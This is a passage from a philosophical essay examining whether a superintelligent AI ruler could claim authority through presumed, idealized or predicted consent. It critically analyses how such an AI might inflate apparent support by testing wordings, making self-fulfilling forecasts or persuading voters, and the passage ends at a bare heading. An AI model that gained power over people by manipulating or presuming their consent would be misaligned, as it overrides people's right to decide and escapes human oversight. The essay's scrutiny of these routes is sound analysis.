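All these voters are awake, however, and Enoch thinks that a conscious person has another claim, which he calls sovereignty. If he asks for the salt and his daughter keeps it from him for the sake of his health, she does not threaten his deepest commitments, but she makes a decision that is his to make, whatever he would have decided in other circumstances. Enoch is confident that sovereignty is central to politics, so he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless". He says that a dictatorship that matched everyone's deep commitments would have that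 in its favour but would still be a dictatorship. A superintelligence might be much better than any human dictator at discovering those commitments, but its subjects would have no more say than a dictator's.

### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, offers a way around Ben's refusal. Consent obtained by threats or deceit has no effect, but in traditional consent theory refusal always has its effect, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund sees no justification for this difference. He proposes that if refusing someone's authority would be morally wrong, the refusal may have no effect, which leaves the person under that authority as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

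In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and Joe refuses. Estlund expects readers to agree that this is wrong. If authority required actual consent, Joe's refusal would free him from hers "because, lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds that implausible and concludes that Joe must obey her. He thinks she has real authority because Joe's duty to obey holds even when she makes minor mistakes. If she sends him for bandages when he correctly believes that finding water is more urgent, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

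It makes no difference whether she asked Joe to accept her authority. His refusal would have had no effect, so he loses nothing of value if he never gets the chance to refuse.

On this theory, if refusing the charter is wrong, the 0.8 billion no votes in the world vote may be null, and the 1.8 billion adults who did not vote are under the ruler's authority too. In effect, support would rise from 56% of adults to 100% without anyone changing their mind. But then the vote was pointless, because a no could never have counted. If refusing is not wrong, Ben's no vote still counts.

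It is much harder to show that Ben's refusal is wrong. Joe can see the injured, knows that airlines train their crews for emergencies, and would give up an hour or two. Ben can't tell whether the ruler is benevolent, and he would give up his share in government for life. Estlund also denies that a task's great value is enough to create authority. Someone organizing the rescue of a drowning swimmer could order other people to help, but the builders of a temple to the true god could not, even if the temple would be immensely valuable. A ruler about to prevent a nuclear war would resemble the rescuer, while one that promised to make a peaceful world richer would be closer to the temple builders.

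Estlund admits that some wrongful refusals keep their force. If a man has often borrowed his friend's car, it may be wrong of him to refuse to lend his own, but the friend still may not take it. Sex is likewise impermissible after a refusal, even if the refusal was wrong. Estlund has no rule for separating these cases from Joe's. He does note that a null refusal of authority creates only a duty to obey, not a permission to interfere with a person or his property. On that basis, Ben might have a duty to pay the ruler's taxes, but the ruler would need a further justification for taking the money by force.

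Joe's case may not require authority at all. Maring (2022) argues in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* that philosophers should not posit authority unnecessarily. Joe already has a duty to help the injured. The best way to help is usually to follow whoever is organizing the rescue, even if she makes small mistakes, because arguing wastes time. Estlund replies to objections of this sort that the reasons to accept someone's authority can differ from the reasons to do what she says if she has none. For example, refusing a driver's requests about looking after her car might be wrong simply because it would be so rude. This distinction shows that his theory isn't circular, but the duty to help still seems to explain what Joe should do.

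Trejo-Mathys notes in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that Estlund, who warned against the "expert/boss fallacy", does not favour rule by experts. Hall, in a thesis on normative consent, thinks the theory cannot establish political authority. If it could, Hall argues, it would bind people to whichever procedures reach the best answers, and those need not be democratic. Rule by a superintelligence would then be an obvious candidate. To resist this, Estlund needs the further requirement he defends in *Democratic Authority* (2008), that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. Ben's doubts about a ruler whose motives nobody can check would surely qualify.

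Edmundson's *Consent and Its Cousins* (2011) explains why philosophers keep looking for such substitutes. Consent is powerful in everyday life, but theories of political obligation that rely on it face a "problem of massive nonconsent", since most people have never consented. Edmundson argues that these theories, including Estlund's, cannot claim enough of consent's virtues to justify political obligation.

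### A Hobbesian argument from an AI race

People who feared an uncontrolled race to build superintelligence might argue that any rational person would authorize a ruler to stop it. Hobbes's reasoning in *Leviathan* is easy to adapt to this argument, although he did not write about machines or a world government.

1. Several countries are trying to build a superintelligence. The first to succeed may dominate the others, so each is afraid of falling behind.
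2. Each therefore works faster than is safe, although all of them would be safer if everyone slowed down. People in Hobbes's state of nature similarly attack their neighbours first out of fear.
3. A promise to slow down is useless unless somebody can enforce it. In Hobbes's words, "covenants, without the sword, are but words".
4. No human government can enforce it, because countries can hide their research and none of them would trust another to police it.
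5. A superintelligence could watch every laboratory without favouring any country.
6. Rational people want above all to survive, so each would authorize it to rule on condition that the others did the same.

Hobbes thought that kings, unlike individuals, could live without a common ruler. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he says that kings are always prepared for war, but that this protects their subjects' industry, so the result is less miserable than a war among individuals. Supporters of rule by a superintelligence could reply that a catastrophe caused by AI would leave no subjects to protect.

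The choice situation is the weaker point, because the conclusion depends on the fourth step removing every alternative except the race. Suppose a future in which people survive and govern themselves is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding extinction, and let *L* be the share of the future's value that a person thinks she would lose under the ruler. The charter is then worth *p* × (1 − *L*) to her. The probabilities in the table are invented.

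| Option | Chance of avoiding extinction | Worth to someone who would lose nothing under the ruler | Worth to someone who would lose a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The charter | 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| A treaty halting development | 92% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the only alternative is the race, the charter is the better choice for anyone who expects to lose less than about 16% of the future's value under the ruler. If the treaty is also available, that threshold falls to about 3%. Someone who expects to lose 10% would therefore accept the charter in the first case and reject it in the second, even though her values and the facts about the ruler are the same. AIPI's poll about a ban on more powerful AI showed that real voters' choices also depend on the alternatives.

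Supporters could dispute the figures. If countries cheated so often that the treaty's chance of avoiding extinction fell to 85%, the person who would lose a tenth would narrowly prefer the charter again. A treaty would also delay the cures that Ana's daughter needs, so Ana might value a future under the treaty at well below 1. These objections are reasonable, but they show that whether rational people would agree depends on the odds of enforcing a treaty.

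The argument also works only if the same countries are untrustworthy in the fourth step and cooperative in the sixth. If they could all agree to obey one ruler, they could probably agree to stop building its rivals. Supporters would answer that the ruler, unlike a treaty, would enforce the agreement. But it could do so only after it existed and every country had let it into its laboratories. Until then, the charter would depend on the same promises as the treaty. Somebody would also have to finish building the ruler during the race, under the pressure that makes it dangerous.

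If a superintelligence already existed, it would be too late for a treaty to halt development. Governments might have spent years refusing to sign one, and could then truthfully tell Ben that his only remaining options were the superintelligence's rule or a continued race to develop AI. A rational person might well choose its rule. Ben could answer that the governments were presuming his agreement from a choice they had narrowed themselves by refusing the treaty he would have wanted.

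## Whether our wiser selves could agree for us

Ben may have voted no because he misunderstood something. The charter's supporters could then argue that he would have voted yes if he had known more and thought for longer. This is an appeal to idealized consent, the hypothetical consent of an improved version of a real person. It looks stronger than an appeal to "any rational adult" because the improved Ben starts from Ben's own beliefs and wishes.

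To idealize someone is to imagine him with more information, better reasoning and time to reflect, and ask what he would then want. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass but would lose that desire if he learned that it held poison. Few people would doubt that his informed attitude is the better one. According to full-information theories of value, which generalize from cases like this, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her.

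### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal to idealize all of humanity is about what a superintelligence should be built to do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that it should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's volition is for box B, even though he decided on box A.

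The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed and estimate how that mind would change. It would also estimate how people would influence one another, since nobody matures in isolation. It would give little weight to wishes that a person would disown. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he did not hate, the AI would not help Fred by killing Steve.

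Yudkowsky names three things that make such an estimate less reliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when an improved Fred might go either way. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today, and it ranges from results he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to results he would find incomprehensible.

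Yudkowsky counts people's extrapolated wishes as coherent when many of them agree strongly and clearly and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where people diverge, the AI should leave their options open. If it cannot make a reliable estimate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", so it would need much more agreement to bring about one particular future than to prevent one.

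The charter would do badly under that rule because it is one particular future and people strongly disagree about it. But Yudkowsky reconsidered the rule in the same essay, worrying that if change always required compromise, humanity could never get rid of the programmers' first design. He therefore moved the rules about agreement to a list of features that people might choose later, and allowed that a strong enough agreement might rewrite the whole system. He says that humanity's volition could then produce a legislative procedure, a constitution or even a god, so the result could be a superintelligent ruler.

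### The last judge and ratification

A system might work as its programmers designed it and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome before anyone started the system for good, and answer only yes or no. He would let the programmers decline to go ahead, but not adjust the result to suit themselves, because that would amount to taking over the world.

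He was unsure whether to have such a judge, because people from the past may judge the future poorly. He thinks most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from their time might have vetoed present-day society. The judge might also be tempted to meddle.

Nick Bostrom took up the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the general approach "indirect normativity". Instead of writing down the right values, the builders specify a method for finding them, and leave the superintelligence to apply it. Bostrom points out that somebody must still choose whose wishes go in, including whether to count people with severe dementia, the dead, future people or animals. He treats ratification as a separate part of the design. Humans might review the system's plans before it carried them out, perhaps with the help of another AI that only answered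 questions and could forecast what the first one would do. (This ratification comes before the event, unlike that of a car owner who accepts a sale she has just discovered.)

Such a review could give voters a preview of the life they were accepting, which the world vote does not, though they would have to trust the forecast. Only the people who took part could consent through it, so a Last Judge who said yes would have agreed only for themselves. If every adult reviewed the plan, the review would be another world vote, and Ben could still say no.

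### Choosing goals and getting permission

Yudkowsky and Bostrom use idealization mainly to choose an AI's goals. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise presents it as a way to choose goals for machines at least as intelligent as people. Used this way, idealization is a method of finding something out, and it can be useful even if it is imperfect. A friend who wants to buy Ana a birthday present tries to imagine what she would like if she knew what was in the shops. If he decides on a bicycle and is nearly right, she will probably be pleased.

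The charter's supporters would be using idealization to get permission, which is like charging the bicycle to Ana's card. Being exactly right about what she would like does not entitle her friend to do that. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. When a critic objected that the system would be a solution from outside humanity, he told her to assign the moral responsibility to the institute that hoped to build it and to its donors. He was accepting responsibility for an intervention that humanity had not authorized.

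Coherence would also bring back the problem of majorities overruling minorities. Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of extrapolated humanity might agree to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that he could not rule this out without imposing his own morality on everyone. He would rely on the Last Judge to stop it. Even if Ben's improved self voted no, humanity's extrapolated volition could still favour the ruler.

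To avoid this, supporters would have to show that each person's own improved self accepts the ruler. That requires each person to have an improved self with a definite answer.

### One person, many ideal selves

An improved Ben would need to know what it is like to live contentedly under the ruler and what it is like to help govern a free country. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could hold all such knowledge in the way full-information theories need. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a lifelong monk who tries gambling does not learn what it is like for a gambler.

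Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. The person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and finally remembers them all. But the person who ends up with all those memories differs from each of the people who lived the lives, and may be unable to judge those lives as they did. The process might also drive him mad. A person's outlook also changes over time, so Ben at thirty and Ben at sixty would have different improved selves, who might give different advice. Finally, Sobel worried that an ideal self might find ordinary human life so limited that he thought the actual person better off dead. Such a self might also give away Ben's share in government with little concern.

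Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. Some choices, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life, determine what sort of person the chooser becomes. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that the argument does not apply to more modest theories, which require a person to know only what she is capable of knowing.

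A modest theory must still specify the order in which Ana learns things. Suppose we score her support for the charter from 0 to 100, and she votes yes above 50. She starts at 60. She would learn more from a year living in a town that the superintelligence governs well, and from a year serving on a council that governs its own town. Suppose that living in the town moves her score halfway to 100, and serving on the council moves it halfway to 0.

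| Ana's support after | Governed town first | Council first |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 60 (yes) | 60 (yes) |
| The first experience | 80 (yes) | 30 (no) |
| The second experience | 40 (no) | 65 (yes) |
| Repeating the first | 70 (yes) | 32.5 (no) |
| Repeating the second | 35 (no) | 66.25 (yes) |

After two years, both versions of Ana have lived in the same town and sat on the same council, but one votes no and the other yes. Repeating the experiences doesn't settle her vote, because each version keeps switching, so the result depends on when the process stops. In the long run her score swings between about 67 and 33, which average exactly 50.

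The numbers are invented, and a defender could say that a better reasoner would give less weight to her latest experience. This is fair when the experiences are evidence about a fact. Someone estimating the chance of a flood should reach the same figure whichever gauge she reads first. But Ana's two years changed how much she cares about having a say, and no measurement shows how much she ought to care.

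The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes the same problem in real lives. In his example, someone follows a woman named Suzy to Delaware for her medical training, takes up her taste for the Stoics and ends up with different values. He sees no guarantee that an ideal version of the process would remove this dependence on accidents. He also finds no natural place to stop extending the process, which he compares to a game of "name the largest number". It could use ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years, but also a hundred copies or a billion years.

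Perhaps a person could choose her own method of reflection, but Carlsmith notes that she may be torn about methods as well as values, and may choose a bad one. If she leaves the choice to her ideal self, she first needs a method for producing that self.

crazy88, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, and a co-author tried to rescue extrapolation from Sobel's objections with an idea they took from Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would form a parliament that votes and makes trades. This could be a sensible way for an AI to learn roughly what Ben values. As a way of getting his permission it has an obvious flaw, because whoever picks the members and the voting rule may decide the result. The proposal's own authors warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane,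 picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, replies more directly, arguing that his objections depend on demanding a judge who never errs. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and no moral theory could meet such a demand. Rough comparison settles many questions. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and nearly everyone's ideal selves would presumably reject a cruel ruler. But a person's ideal selves would probably split over a benevolent ruler with permanent power.

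The same discussion quotes an argument by Enoch from 2005 that raises a problem even if they all agree. We change a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, no reading could be wrong and we would have no reason to maintain the watch. Similarly, supporters might want an improved Ben because he would be better at judging whether the ruler ought to rule. His agreement would then be only evidence, and the ruler's authority would depend on whatever he is judging, much as Dworkin said of hypothetical contracts. If supporters instead think that agreement itself creates the authority, they need some other reason to prefer the improved Ben's agreement to the answer Ben gave.

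### When the ideal self says yes and the person says no

If every reasonable way of improving Ben would lead him to accept the charter, though, he would have a good reason to reconsider. He would be foolish to ignore a friend who knew him well, understood the charter better than he did, and told him he was making a mistake. An improved Ben would be better informed than any friend.

Ben might still sensibly decline the advice. An adviser who fully appreciates every option may have to acquire feelings that the real person lacks. Rosati infers that a person may not care about what her ideal adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a fully informed self can reasonably want a person to have a desire only within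 the limits of what it could reliably convey to him. On that view, if the improved Ben could never explain his new desires, he could not reasonably want the original Ben to share them.

Rosati also objected that full-information theories tie a person to her present motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motives. On this view, a man who wishes he were braver might accept the advice of a braver self, even though it frightens him.

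But good advice doesn't give a friend the right to sign for Ben. If he refuses to sell his house because he has misread the surveyor's report, she can show him the right page. If he still refuses, she can't forge his signature, and a sale made that way would be void even if he would have thanked her a year later. He has the right to decide whether to sell his house, including when he decides badly.

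Yudkowsky applies almost the same rule between humans. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might need different precautions, because a genie that explains the danger of Fred's wish and then grants it anyway isn't helping him. That is a good reason for the genie to refuse a disastrous request, but it doesn't justify granting a wish Fred hasn't made, and Ben hasn't asked for anything.

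Counting the improved Ben's yes as Ben's own faces a dilemma that depends on the distance between them. If the distance is short, Ben would agree after an explanation, so the organizers can explain the matter and ask him again. If it is too long for explanation to work, the improved Ben is so unlike Ben that it is hard to see why his agreement is Ben's. Letting an improved self answer for someone looks most reasonable when the distance is short and the person can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient, but Ben is awake and has years to listen.

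Carlsmith makes a related point about a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was treating that self as something he had to obey. But "your counterfactual self does not bind you," Carlsmith writes. A person can consider what he would become under certain conditions and still reject it.

### The case for our considered wishes

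The best reply is that people themselves don't want their mistakes to count. Loeb describes a man who wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence lawyer, not the accused. He would be appalled if anyone had acted on his first wish. Nearly everybody has regretted a decision made in ignorance or anger, and most people hope that others will take account of what they really care about. Yudkowsky's proposal reflects this by extrapolating people only in the ways they would want. On this view, a ruler that followed Ben's ballot paper would be giving the marks he made more weight than what he really cares about.

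There is a lot of truth in this, and it explains why fraud invalidates consent. But people can want their considered wishes to count without wanting somebody else to work out what those wishes would be. A bride would want to be told that her fiancé was already married, but she would not want a registrar to marry her to the man she would have chosen after ten more years of reflection, even if the registrar could identify him. Much of what people value in choosing a spouse, or a government, is making the choice themselves.

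People can ask others to override them. Someone going to a party may tell a friend to take his car keys if he gets drunk, whatever he says later. The friend may then take them, because he actually told her to while he was sober. Voters could likewise sign a statement that they wanted the superintelligence to act on their considered wishes rather than their votes. Ana might sign it, but Ben would not. Such a statement would be express consent and would have to meet the same conditions as any other.

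Supporters could say that an improved Ben would agree to be ruled by the superintelligence. But the improved Ben might think its rule would be good for the real Ben and still think that nobody should impose it on him while he objects, just as a father may hope that his daughter becomes a doctor without wanting to enrol her in medical school by force.

### A veto without a signature

Idealization could have the more modest job of stopping a handover that people have accepted by mistake. The charter would then need actual people to agree and their improved selves to have no serious objection.

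| | Improved selves accept | Improved selves object |
|---|---|---|
| Actual person accepts | Consent, if it meets the usual conditions | Stop, explain the objection and ask again |
| Actual person refuses | No consent, but good reason to explain and ask again | No consent |

Doctors work in much this way. If a patient has signed a consent form for an operation but her surgeon learns that she is allergic to the anaesthetic, he must not go ahead just because she signed. A veto can rest on weaker grounds than an authorization because, like a refusal, it leaves people's rights as they were. This fits Yudkowsky's original idea that a warning from our future selves should need less agreement than an instruction.

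Disagreement among ideal selves matters less when they are used as a veto. If half of Ana's possible ideal selves accept the ruler and half refuse, we can't say that the ideal Ana has agreed, but we clearly have a reason to wait. The veto needs a threshold, since someone's ideal self would object to almost anything. It can also do harm. If the ruler could have saved Ana's daughter, a mistaken veto might kill her. And if Ana understands the objection and still wants the ruler for herself, continuing to block her would be paternalistic. The veto should therefore only delay her in matters that concern her alone, but be firmer where her vote would help bind other people permanently.

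In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky now describes idealization, even as a goal for AI, as something to attempt with an extremely advanced system only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. Other researchers have tried to keep actual people involved at each stage of reflection. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to contentious questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and help them put into words the values behind their answers. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered better than others. About 89% of the participants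 felt the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the result fair even if their own value had not come out on top.

In this method, real people decide what counts as becoming wiser, so nobody has to trust a machine's forecast of their ideal selves. But the participants were guiding a chatbot's answers, which committed them to very little. If 11% of the world's adults felt badly represented by such a process, that would be more than 600 million people. Ben could follow the whole map, see how people who once shared his view came to accept the ruler, and still think they had become less wise.

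## When the ruler predicts the answer instead of asking

Supporters of the charter could appeal to what Ben would say as he is, rather than what a wiser Ben would say. This is predicted consent, which replaces asking actual people with a forecast of what they would say if asked. Suppose the superintelligence models every adult on earth from their messages, purchases, medical records and past conversations with it. It predicts that 80% of them would say yes to the charter and declares itself authorized. Nobody has to register voters, translate the charter or guard polling stations in a war zone.

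Unlike idealized consent, a forecast of Ben's answer takes him as he is, including his prejudices, bad moods and misreadings of the charter. It is also easier to check, because anyone can hand Ben a ballot paper and compare his answer with the forecast, whereas no one can meet his wiser self. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades, though about illness and politics rather than a superintelligent ruler.

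### How well anyone can predict a person's answer

Doctors already rely on such forecasts when they ask a relative what an unconscious patient would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how accurate these forecasts are. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, then asked each patient's relative or chosen representative to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had picked did no better than next of kin.

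The same researchers then tried a crude formula, which predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of easier scenarios, the formula was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. The formula used no information about the individual patient, but it was as accurate as the relatives because most patients want the same thing.

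For the same reason, a forecast can have a high accuracy rate and still be bad. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a drug that dissolves blood clots after a stroke, and their relatives guessed correctly 96% of the time. But only five patients said they would refuse the drug, and the relatives of four of them guessed that they would accept it. Guessing yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time but wrong about all five who refused.

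In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to infer a patient's wishes from her age, religion, education and similar facts. Critics objected that this would treat her as an average of people like her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggested instead training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites an early prototype by another team that was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as a relative.

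The best-known test outside medicine is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants then took a standard social survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model what they knew about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. In the latest version of the study, most of the simulations use Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

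| Basis of the forecast | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

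People often quote this study as showing 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure, from the original results, is relative to how consistently the participants themselves answered, and is not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. Interviews didn't help the model predict what people did in games for real money, where it was no more accurate than a forecast that gave everybody the average choice. A vote on the charter would have much higher stakes than a survey answer.

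Other researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and the twins new questions, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, and scored each twin by how close its answers came to the person's. Random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, and the same language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, so the 500 answers improved accuracy very little. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did.

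Park and colleagues got better results, perhaps because they used interviews and a newer model. Their richest simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they simulated. A superintelligence with decades of a person's messages might predict that person far better than either group's simulations did.

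Group totals are already easier to predict than individual answers. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports simulations of a Czech election whose errors were similar in size to those of late opinion polls. But Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that a set of forecasts can match a population's average while containing no information about who answered what. Shuffling the forecast answers among the people would not change the total. An accurate total is enough for an election pollster but not for establishing consent, which each person gives or withholds individually.

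Dissenters may be the hardest people to predict. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), the models were least accurate about parties at the political extremes, and most of their mistakes seemed to involve members who had voted against their own group.

### Fifty-nine million wrong answers

Suppose the superintelligence gets 99% of adults right. Among 5.9 billion adults it would still get 59 million wrong, roughly the population of Italy.

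If 80% of all adults would really vote yes and the forecast is equally reliable about both sides, it counts 47 million supporters as refusing and 12 million refusers as consenting. If it leans towards the common answer, as the twins did, nearly all of the 59 million people it gets wrong could be refusers counted as consenting. Announced support would be 79% in the first case and 81% in the second, so it would be hard to tell from the total which kind of error the forecast had made.

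A voter can ask for a recount because the paper ballot still exists, but a woman whom the forecast wrongly counts as consenting has no ballot to recount. If she protests, the ruler can reply that she would have said yes on the day of the forecast and has changed her mind since. That reply might be true, since Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

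People can check a forecast only while somebody is still willing to ask. Earp and colleagues meet a version of this problem in medicine, where an unconscious patient can't say whether the forecast about her was right, so they would test predictors on people who can still answer. Nearly all the adults who would take part in the world vote can still answer, but testing the forecast on every one of them would mean holding the vote.

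### If the forecast were never wrong

Suppose the superintelligence predicts every ballot correctly. It knows that Ana would vote yes and Ben no, and it claims authority only over people like Ana. This claim is much better than the charter's because it leaves Ben out.

Even an accurate prediction of consent replaces a promise with a forecast of one. A bank might know for certain that Ana would sign for a $10,000 loan at 5%, but it could not pay the money into her account and demand repayments on that basis. Until she signs, she can ask for 4%, wait a month or decide that she doesn't need a new kitchen. Supporters can reply that a perfect forecast would already include her second thoughts. The bank would then know exactly which debt she would have taken on, but she would not owe it unless she agreed to it herself.

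Doctors do act on forecasts of what patients would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. Better forecasting helps only with the factual question. The moral claim holds only while the patient can't answer. Ana can answer, so an accurate forecast gives the ruler no reason to skip asking her.

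People may also care about how others learn their wishes. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues discuss the objection that patients have preferences about how a decision is made as well as about the treatment. Ana could be ready to vote yes and still be furious that nobody asked her. A perfect forecaster would predict these preferences too. If it forecast that 80% would accept its rule but only 30% would let a forecast count as their vote, its own forecast would be a reason not to count forecasts as votes. If it forecast that 90% would allow the method, that permission would also be a prediction, which nobody had actually given. People could give it by signing a statement, as they could for their considered wishes, but only for themselves.

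A system able to model the minds of 5.9 billion people could presumably also ask them directly. The more accurate its forecasts are and the fewer resources they take, the weaker its excuse for not asking. That excuse is good only while an emergency leaves no time for a vote.

### Which question the forecast answers

Any forecast of an answer assumes a particular question. AIPI's poll showed how much support can depend on the alternative offered. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that it also matters whether people vote in secret or in public. A secret ballot shields voters from coercion and a public one holds them to account, so the same people may vote differently in each, and neither result is obviously their real will.

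An ordinary referendum has one wording, which both sides can read and criticize before the vote. A ruler that can simulate everybody could test thousands of wordings and report the one that wins. Suppose there are fifty fair ways to put the question, and a doubtful voter has a 10% chance of saying yes to each, independently of the others. She would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of accepting at least one, so the ruler could truthfully announce that she would agree under some wording. Saying that someone would agree under every fair wording is a far stronger claim, since even a firm supporter with a 90% chance of accepting each would have only a 0.5% chance of accepting all fifty. Real answers to similar questions are not independent, which narrows the gap, but the two claims still differ for anyone who wavers.

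A predicted answer should have to stay the same across different wordings of the question, even though a real vote uses only one. A real voter reads the question and acts by answering it. A ruler that only predicts her answer has no such act to rely on, so it needs evidence that her answer is stable, and an answer that changes with the phrasing isn't stable.

Current simulations would be unreliable at estimating how much a wording sways people. When Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, the effects in even their best simulations were typically about five times too large. But the simulations got the relative sizes of the effects nearly right, so a similar system might still identify the wording that helped it most.

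The ruler would also choose how to count the preferences it predicted. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options, which fits the charter if the options are a ruler, an adviser and no superintelligence at all. Four voters rank them in that order. Two prefer the adviser, then none, then the ruler, and one prefers none, then the adviser, then the ruler. If only first choices count, the ruler wins with four of the seven votes. If each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second, the adviser wins by nine points to eight, so even a perfect forecast of the rankings would not settle which option should win.

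### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A forecast about people can change what they do. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, showed in 1954 that a pollster who knew how voters react to polls could publish a forecast that would come true because they had read it. Suppose 30% of adults will accept the ruler whatever happens, 30% will refuse, and the other 40% will go along with whichever side they expect to win. The superintelligence would get 70% support if it forecast 70%, and 30% if it forecast 30%. Either forecast would be accurate, so it could choose which one came true.

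The ruler could also change people's views before predicting them. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites research in which conversations with language models changed registered voters' opinions of candidates, and a superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than any present model. An adviser that talks to Ana every day could improve its forecast of her by learning more about her, or by making her more like its model of her, for example by steering her towards the views of people it already predicts well. If her answers become easier to predict, the reason may only be that she has become easier to influence.

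Some people would react the other way. Revel and Pénigaud open their paper with a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator suspects that if anyone found the formula for human wishes, people would stop wishing. If Ben's brother learned that the model predicted he would vote yes, he might vote no out of spite. The superintelligence could keep its forecasts secret to avoid this, but then nobody could dispute them before it took power.

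### Declaring its own victory

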